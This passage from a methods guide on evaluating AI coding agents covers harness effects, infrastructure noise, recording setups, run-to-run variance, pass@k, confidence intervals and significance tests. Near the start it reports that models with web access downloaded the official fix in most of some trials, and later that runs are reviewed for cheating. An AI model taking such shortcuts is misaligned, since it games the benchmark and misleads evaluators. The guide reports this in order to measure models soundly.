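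Individual tools often matter less than one would expect. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then the shell through which a model runs commands, and then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. Web access mattered more. In early runs that allowed it, the models downloaded the official fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access.

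### Reasoning settings and limits

More reasoning usually costs more and does not always help. Snorkel AI publishes a leaderboard for a coding benchmark that lists each model's effort setting and cost. By its strict measure, GPT-6 Astra passed 29 of 196 checkpoints at medium effort and 32 at extra-high effort, which cost about three times as much per checkpoint. The two runs also used different versions of Codex, and the difference of three checkpoints could be due to chance. The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses they tested.

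A limit on response length can penalise a model for writing long responses. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length, and 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's trials on the larger set ended that way, 33 of them in failure. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 trials, but prompted the model to continue. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076), but it supports the idea that the limit caused some of the failures.

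Under a time limit, a model's score also depends on how fast the developer's servers respond, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours for each task so that the leading models rarely run out of time.

### The computing environment

In 2026 Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing system. Each trial runs in a container, an isolated workspace with its own memory and processing power, and the benchmark recommends how much of each to provide for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

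For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model, harness and tasks with six resource allowances, from the strict recommendation to no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points in total. Up to three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented system failures, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate barely moved, because most of the trials affected would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, system failures fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the benchmark became easier once the model could use approaches that needed a lot of memory.

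The memory limit can also change which model scores highest. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model to data, some language models begin by installing a large collection of scientific software, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

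Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed share of computing resources and a higher limit at which it is stopped, with the two close enough that scores at each level differ by no more than chance would explain. Terminal-Bench has since set its limits this way. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

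The company that serves a model can also affect its score, especially for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI found hosts that cut off answers early, allowed less output than they advertised, or rejected requests when busy. In one case, the service that forwarded requests to the host did not pass on the reasoning setting, so three levels of effort gave the same score. Hosts made more mistakes with a recently released model than with an established one. A tester who measures every model in its first week could therefore underrate each new release, and should retest at least some of them a month or two later.

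### A fixed setup or the best one

One defensible way to track progress over several years is to run every model in the same setup, so that differences between scores come from the models. This supports a claim such as "newer models solve more of these tasks in this harness". For example, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the success rate in mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Opus 4.5. Developers' own setups gave scores 2% to 4% higher for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation.

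The other rule is to give each model the best setup the tester can find. This supports claims about what people can achieve with the models and tools available at a given time. Part of any gain may then come from better harnesses, or from unequal effort if the tester spends two weeks on the newest model and an afternoon on an old one. The tester can limit that inequality by allowing each model the same number of candidate setups and the same budget for trying them.

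CORE-Bench shows how far the two rules can diverge. These are the scores before HAL corrected some grading errors.

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 78% |

An evaluation that used only CORE-Agent would have shown Opus falling from 51% to 42% between versions 4.1 and 4.5, while one that used only Claude Code would have shown it rising from 42% to 78%. With the better harness for each model, the gain is 27 points, but no one can say how much of it is due to the model, because the answer depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first. Changing the model first appears to lower the score by 9 points, and changing the harness then raises it by 36. If the harness is changed first, the two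 effects are swapped.

A tester can check whether a series has this problem by running a few models under both rules. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long research tasks and found the same order in a shared harness, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode. A fixed setup would have been enough to rank those three. If the two rules give different results, the tester should publish both series and say which one supports each claim.

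Testers can also measure how much a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Ben Sghaier (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran one model in 35 successive releases of a harness. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, with no matching gain in quality, so a tester looking for the best setup should try older releases too.

### Tuning, freezing and checking

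METR compromises between the two rules by choosing each model's harness from a small set. It first sets up access to the model and learns how it behaves. For open models, it also has to find a host that runs the model correctly and does not keep the private tasks.

METR then does its elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses the harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a tool that the model can't call properly. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using the same harness for both would have put one model at a disadvantage.

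METR measures the model on a separate, larger test set, and the tester should freeze the setup before running that test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks under any of ten setups. The ten scores will differ by luck, and the highest will typically be about 58%. A tester who chose the setup with the highest test score would report about 8 points of ability that the model doesn't have. Choosing on the development set avoids this, because a lucky score there doesn't carry over to the test set.

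METR makes six independent runs of each task, or about 1,000 trials per model. In theory these take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, some tasks need repair and METR often has to restart trials.

Evaluators should decide in advance which broken trials to run again. Liu and Han exclude trials lost to a fault in the computing system, but count those that reach a limit on steps, time or output, because a user would experience the same failure. Excluding too many trials can make the score uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two models, because of infrastructure problems. The score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the results of the other 23 tasks.

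After the runs, METR reviews them for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens. In the harness comparison, it gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per trial. The score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. Raising the budget is more informative than counting how many trials exhausted it, because a stuck model will use up almost any budget. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed trial produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

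### Scores with their costs

Two setups with similar scores can differ greatly in token use and cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 trials in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

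A better score can cost less. HAL's page for *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87.16 for running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with Claude Code, while its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $168.99 with CORE-Agent, where the model scored much lower. Reporting cost also shows progress that success rates don't measure, such as a new model matching last year's best score for a tenth of the money.

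A single pair of numbers still doesn't show how a model would do with a different budget. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks with a budget of $1 per task and 55% with $10, while model B solves 40% and 70%. A is better at $1 and B at $10, so the tester should plot the success rate against the budget. METR draws such a curve from one set of trials. For each token budget, it counts the trials that had not finished within that budget as failures. This may understate what a model could do with a small budget, because METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left and might have worked faster if given fewer.

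The tester should record token counts as well as prices, because prices change. The counts should separate new input, repeated input and output. An agent resends most of its earlier work to the model at every step. Developers charge less for this repeated input, but the discount varies. In Liu and Han's experiment, one developer charged 29% of the normal input price and another charged 3%. HAL's costs do not include such discounts, so actual bills would probably be lower.

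### What to record

Once a developer has withdrawn a model, later testers need a record detailed enough that they can run new models on the same test and check the old results.

| Part of the setup | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of the trials, host and type of connection; for an open model, the weights and the software that ran it |
| Prompt | The full text, including instructions that the harness adds |
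| Harness | A copy of the exact release, any changes to it, the list of tools and the rules for web access |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and other options, as actual values |
| Limits | Tokens, response length, steps and time, and how many trials reached each limit |
| Environment | A copy of the container, its guaranteed and maximum memory, and its processors |
| Tasks and grader | The exact version of both, with all their files |
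| Results | Every transcript, final answer and grade, the token counts, and the reason for each exclusion or repeat |

Epoch AI reasonably runs models at their default temperature, but a developer can change the default, so recording a setting only as "default" is not enough. Harnesses also change quickly. Liu and Han recorded the versions they used, and most of their Claude Code runs used releases between 2.1.259 and 2.1.273. They also published a table of the settings they held fixed and listed the conditions that still differed between harnesses. Small differences can matter. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses used a different copy of a common program from the one the grader used, and this spoiled 13 trials.

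If testers save a model's answers, they can regrade them with a corrected grader even after the model is withdrawn. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what each change requires. A change in the first number means that testers must run the trials again, for example because the tasks or memory limits are different. A change in the second means that they can regrade saved work, and a change in the third leaves the results valid. A withdrawn model can't be run again, so its scores don't carry over when the first number changes. Whoever maintains a long series of scores should therefore keep the old version working and run new models on it as well.

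It also helps to include an open model whose weights the tester has saved. If someone later rebuilds the setup and that model's score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the setup has changed.

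## Repeating trials and reporting the variance

A model's benchmark score changes from one run to the next, even when the setup stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations ran through all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% in one harness, with runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each could easily report a gain of two or three points that is due to chance.

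Small differences early in a trial can determine its outcome. In two trials on a task from Django, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

### The variance of a score

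*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula for the uncertainty of a benchmark score. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random from a large population and runs K trials on each. For each task, the model has a true success rate x, which the tester can only estimate from the K trials. Each trial scores 1 or 0, varying by chance around x with a variance (the average squared difference from x) of x(1 − x). This variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model solves the task half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it.

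Averaging K independent trials divides the variance due to luck by K. The task's average can still be far from the population's average, because the task may be unusually easy or hard. Luck and difficulty are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over n independent tasks divides the total by n:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

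The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller works through a case in which the success rates, x, range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. With 100 tasks and one trial on each, the variance is (1/12 + 1/6) / 100 = 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.05, or 5.0 percentage points.

| Trials per task | Standard error with 100 tasks | Standard error if every trial used a new task |
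|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 0 |

The first few repeats reduce the standard error considerably, but only adding tasks can bring it below 2.9 points. For a fixed number of trials, new tasks always give a more precise score than repeats.

Tasks cost money to write and check, though, so repeating trials can still be a better use of a budget than adding tasks. If a task costs W and a trial costs T, the formula gives the lowest standard error for a given budget when K = √((W / T) × (variance within tasks / variance between tasks)). In Miller's case the ratio of variances is 2, so if a task costs $200 and a trial costs $4, the best K is √(50 × 2), or 10. If the tester will use the same tasks for ten models, each task costs $20 per model, and the best K falls to about 3.

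The tester can estimate the two variances from a small pilot. For a task with c successes in K trials, c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)) estimates the variance within that task, and the tester averages this over all tasks. To estimate the variance between tasks, the tester takes the variance of the tasks' average scores and subtracts the average within-task variance divided by K.

The standard error of the final score is simpler to calculate. The tester takes each task's average, finds the standard deviation of those n averages, and divides it by √n. A common mistake is to treat 1,000 trials on 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results. In Miller's case, this would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.2.

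Real tasks may not be spread so evenly in difficulty. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, the variance between tasks would be 1/6 and the variance within them 1/12, the reverse of Miller's case. With 100 such tasks, even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.1 points. "Never" is approximate, because a task that a model fails in all six of METR's usual trials could still have a success rate of up to 39%.

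These figures all apply to claims about the whole population of tasks. For a claim about only the benchmark's own tasks, the variance between tasks drops out of the formula, and the standard error in Miller's case would be 4.1 points with one trial per task and 1.3 points with ten.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

Much of the luck comes from random sampling, but Miller advises against trying to remove it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its success rates on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it will always be right on the questions where its success rate was above half and always wrong on the others. The variance within questions falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between them rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error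 with 100 questions is still 5.0 points, and repeats no longer reduce it.

The average can change too. If the success rates range from one third to 1, the model scores 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at zero, so the tester has measured something different. For questions with one-token answers, it is better to read off the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, if the developer makes it available. This probability is the model's success rate on the question, without the randomness of sampling.

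Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make long trials repeatable. The computers that run a model round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on what other requests they are processing, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores at temperature zero still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points between runs, no lower than at the usual temperatures. The score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero in one of the harnesses, while the score of Devstral 2, a larger coding model, hardly changed.

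### What the spread between runs leaves out

Many testers run a benchmark several times and report only the standard deviation of the scores. Wang points out that this leaves out the variance from the choice of tasks.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For one trial on each of 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, which covers both random variation between runs and the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks therefore contributes about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 points. Calculating it from the spread between runs alone would give 0.5 points, because that leaves out the choice of tasks. Repeats help more when the tester compares two models on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

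Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs according to the size of the improvement the tester wants to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each. These numbers again account only for random variation between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

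The variation is much larger on small mathematics benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on two competition sets, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). They report variation of up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The larger figures are probably the differences between the best and worst runs, although the paper calls them standard deviations. With 30 pass/fail problems, the standard deviation between independent runs can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points.

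Some published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. The developers of the three Open-RS models had trained a small DeepSeek model further and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7%, and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these gains was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which started from the same DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%, and its improvement held up on other benchmarks too.

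Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. That is good advice for reducing luck, but more runs can't make 30 problems represent competition mathematics in general. If the problems varied in difficulty as evenly as in Miller's case, ten runs would lower the standard error from 9.1 to 5.8 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 5.3.

An average score can also stay steady while the results on individual tasks change from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The scores ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, yet the model solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. A single run therefore gave a good estimate of the overall score but little information about whether GPT-4 could fix a particular bug.

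A few runs also give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build 32 web applications through a series of requests, ran its closed models three times each. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, far too little to rank them. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8 times the calculated one, so Fable 5's grade may vary more than these runs suggest. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tested. That measures the variation on that task quite precisely, but scores on other tasks could vary much more or much less.

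### Tasks that come in groups

The variance formula assumes that the tester drew each task independently. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, which statisticians call clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so each further question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new passage.

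Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for these groups. Accounting for them raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The DROP score was therefore about as precise as a score from 1,000 independent questions, and the score from MGSM's 2,500 questions was about as precise as one from 700. The effect was smaller on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

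To account for the groups, the tester subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the results within each group. The tester then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of tasks. If the scores within a group are unrelated, this gives about the same answer as the ordinary formula. If the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, each group counts as one task. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

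Coding benchmarks also have groups of related tasks. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 projects, and a model that works well with Django's code probably has an advantage on all the Django tasks. But adjusting for groups is unreliable with only 12 of them, for the same reason that the ordinary formula is unreliable with few tasks.

### Small benchmarks and scores near the limits

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks with known success rates and found that, with 100 tasks, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the results,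 were also too narrow.

The standard error formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. If it solves 19, the confidence interval extends to 105%, an impossible score.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval. If p is the score, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96, its two ends are

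(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval. It first assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates this with the results. After c successes in n tasks, the success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate both intervals.

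| Tasks solved | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

For a score in the middle of the range, the choice of method matters little, even with 20 tasks. The average of 92.5% in the simulation is low partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which includes the rates at which the usual formula does worst. But leading models often score near 100% on a benchmark, and the better intervals take no more work to compute, so there is little reason to use the usual formula with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

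Both replacements are designed for one pass or fail result per task. A tester who has run several trials per task can put the average score into Wilson's formula, with n as the number of tasks rather than trials. If anything, the resulting interval will be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a Bayesian method for grouped tasks, which suits repeated trials because the trials on one task form a group. On small simulated benchmarks with grouped tasks, it was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true success rate as often as they should.

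### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two models with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task in half of its trials.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4: at least one success in four trials | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4: four successes in four trials | 50% | 6% |
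| Standard error with 100 tasks, one trial each | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error with 100 tasks, ten trials each | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |

With one trial per task, a tester can't tell these models apart, but users would quickly notice the difference. They could learn which tasks to give model A and then rely on it, but they would have to check everything that model B did. If checking takes little effort, B is more useful. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks fall between these extremes.

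To measure pass@k and pass^k, a tester needs at least k trials on each task, and preferably more. Chen and colleagues show that estimating a task's success rate, p, from the trials and then calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on a task, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the tester runs two trials. There is a 25% chance that both fail, which gives an estimate of 0, a 50% chance that one succeeds, which gives 1 − 0.5², or 75%, and a 25% chance that both succeed, which gives 100%. The estimate therefore averages 62.5%, which is too low. Estimating pass^2 as p² gives an average of 37.5% when the true value is 25%, which makes the model look more reliable than it is.

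The unbiased method is to imagine drawing k of the K completed trials at random. If c of the K trials succeeded, the chance that all k of the drawn trials failed is C(K − c, k) / C(K, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

In the example with two trials, pass@2 is now 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise, so its average is the correct 75%. For a task with two successes in ten trials, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while the biased formula gives 67%. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

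The tester applies these formulas to each task and then averages the results over the benchmark. Applying them to the benchmark's average success rate instead would give badly wrong results. In the harness where DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. These would have been 88% and 0.5% if it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, and both would have been 34.4% if it had always solved the same 34.4% of tasks.

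The trials must also be independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas hold only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. An agent that works on a database needs a fresh copy for every trial. The temperature should be the same for each measure, or at least reported. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

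*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task, because customer-service agents have to treat every customer correctly. In the benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Another language model plays the customer and words its requests differently each time, so some of the inconsistency comes from differences between the conversations, which a real agent would also have to handle.

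### Consistency on easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, uses the same measures. The table gives results for repeated trials of each question, averaged over all 544 questions.

| Model and effort setting | One trial | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% |
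| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% |

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort did not increase its pass@4, the share of questions it solved at least once in four trials, but it made the model much more consistent. At the higher setting, nearly all its remaining failures were on questions it got wrong almost every time. A tester who reported only pass@4 would have missed this improvement.

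Extra reasoning improved Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency much less on visual questions than on mathematical and rule-following ones. The questions came in families of four, and the model tried each question four times. From low to high reasoning effort, its chance of succeeding in all 16 trials rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something points, made up 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models.

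Repeating one question could not have revealed many of these weaknesses. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in all four trials on 93.8% of questions. If failures on related questions were independent, it would succeed in all 16 trials on 77.4% (0.938⁴) of the four-question families. It actually did so on 80.5%, so failing one question was only weakly linked to failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question.

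Different models often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 failures in 108 trials. The other three versions had 11 failures in total. Something about that version was hard for nearly all the models, so their failures were not random.

Requiring 16 successes in a row also magnifies the effect of grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would pass all 16 trials only 85% of the time. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct, or 0.3% of all trials. If errors occurred at random at that rate, they would lower a perfect model's score by four or five points. The actual drop is probably smaller, because doubtful answers tend to be concentrated in a few ambiguous questions.

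The benchmark has no figure for how consistently one person answers the same question. Four different people tried each family's first question, and all four were right in 86 of the 136 families, or 63%. That is not how often one person would be right four times, which would be hard to measure because people remember their earlier answers.

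## Deciding whether one model is better than another

Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Model A solves 350 (70%) and model B solves 365 (73%). Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 95% intervals run from 66% to 74% for A and from 69% to 77% for B.

Requiring that two such error bars not overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether a difference is real. The bars here would stop overlapping only at a gap of 7.9 points, which allows for the unlikely case that A's score is far too high and B's is also far too low. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points here, so a gap of 5.6 points would be enough. Some charts draw bars of only one standard error on each side, which makes the test too lenient. When two of these bars just clear each other, chance alone would produce a gap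 at least that large 16% of the time.

### Comparing the models task by task

Even 2.9 points is too much, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. Miller therefore recommends subtracting A's result from B's on each task, finding the standard deviation of the 500 differences and dividing it by √500. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, the same answer comes from

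paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is 3 points plus or minus 4, or about −1 to +7. B is more likely than not to be the better model, but the test hasn't established it.

A count of the tasks leads to the same conclusion. These numbers match the scores and the correlation:

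| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 306 | 44 |
| A fails | 59 | 91 |

The models had the same result on 397 tasks, so those tasks don't help to choose between them. B won 59 of the other 103. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those 103 tasks, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 17% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which suits comparisons where each model has one pass or fail per task. With repeated trials, the tester averages each model's results on a task, then subtracts one average from the other. If some tasks are related, the comparison needs the same adjustment for groups as a single score does.

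A correlation of 0.5 between two models' results is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on a task is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result. The standard error of the difference is then about the same as that of one score, which is a useful rule when developers publish only totals. Per-task results give a better estimate where they are available. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses those that SWE-bench publishes. The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 tasks, including 378 that both solved. The standard error of the difference between them is 1.2 points, while Wang's rule would give 1.8.

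### How many tasks a comparison needs

A tester can turn this calculation round before running anything and ask how many tasks it would take to detect a gain of a given size. This is called power analysis. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the gain and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. In the example, V is 0.204 and d is 0.03, so the tester needs about 1,780 tasks. With 500 tasks, a real 3-point gain would produce a significant result only about 32% of the time, and the smallest gain the tester could expect to detect is 5.7 points.

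The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the correlation between the two models' scores. If the models took separate sets of tasks, the tester would need about 3,550 tasks for each. If they took the same tasks and their scores had a correlation of 0.75, 890 tasks would be enough. A correlation that high is more typical of two versions of one model than of unrelated models.

Repeated trials also help, because they shrink the part of V that comes from luck. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that luck typically contributed more than twice as much as the choice of tasks to the standard error of a difference. If it contributes exactly twice as much, luck makes up four fifths of V, and the requirements for detecting a 3-point gain are as follows.

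| Trials per task | Tasks needed | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 1,070 | 2,130 |
| 4 | 710 | 2,840 |
| 10 | 500 | 4,970 |
| No limit | 360 | |

With ten trials per task, the 500 tasks in the example would be just enough. Repeated trials help less when different tasks are hard for each model, because more of V then comes from the tasks. They helped a lot in an example from Wang. Two models trained from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

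Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969. Under the calculation's own assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so the answer should be 727. But the calculation also assumes that chance doesn't affect a model's score on a question. With the corrected variance and one pass/fail trial per question, the same example requires about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 is too few for most coding benchmarks.

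Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each pair of neighbours among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Neighbours' scores typically differed by one task. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly on the same test.

Discarding the tasks that all the leading models solve doesn't help to separate them. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that distinguished at least some of the top 20, the spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 points to 18.7. The statistical test still didn't separate any models ranked next to each other, because the discarded tasks had never affected its result. They estimate that separating a typical pair of leading neighbours would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind, or about 900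 if the two models disagreed just as often but one of them won 60% of the disagreements. A benchmark with such uneven disagreements would be more informative, but picking tasks because one model does better on them would decide the result in advance.

### "No detectable gain" and "no gain"

Suppose a new model scores 70.5% on the 500 tasks and its predecessor scored 70%. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that progress has stopped. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3.5 to +4.5 points, so the result is compatible with a small decline, no change, or a gain that many users would notice.

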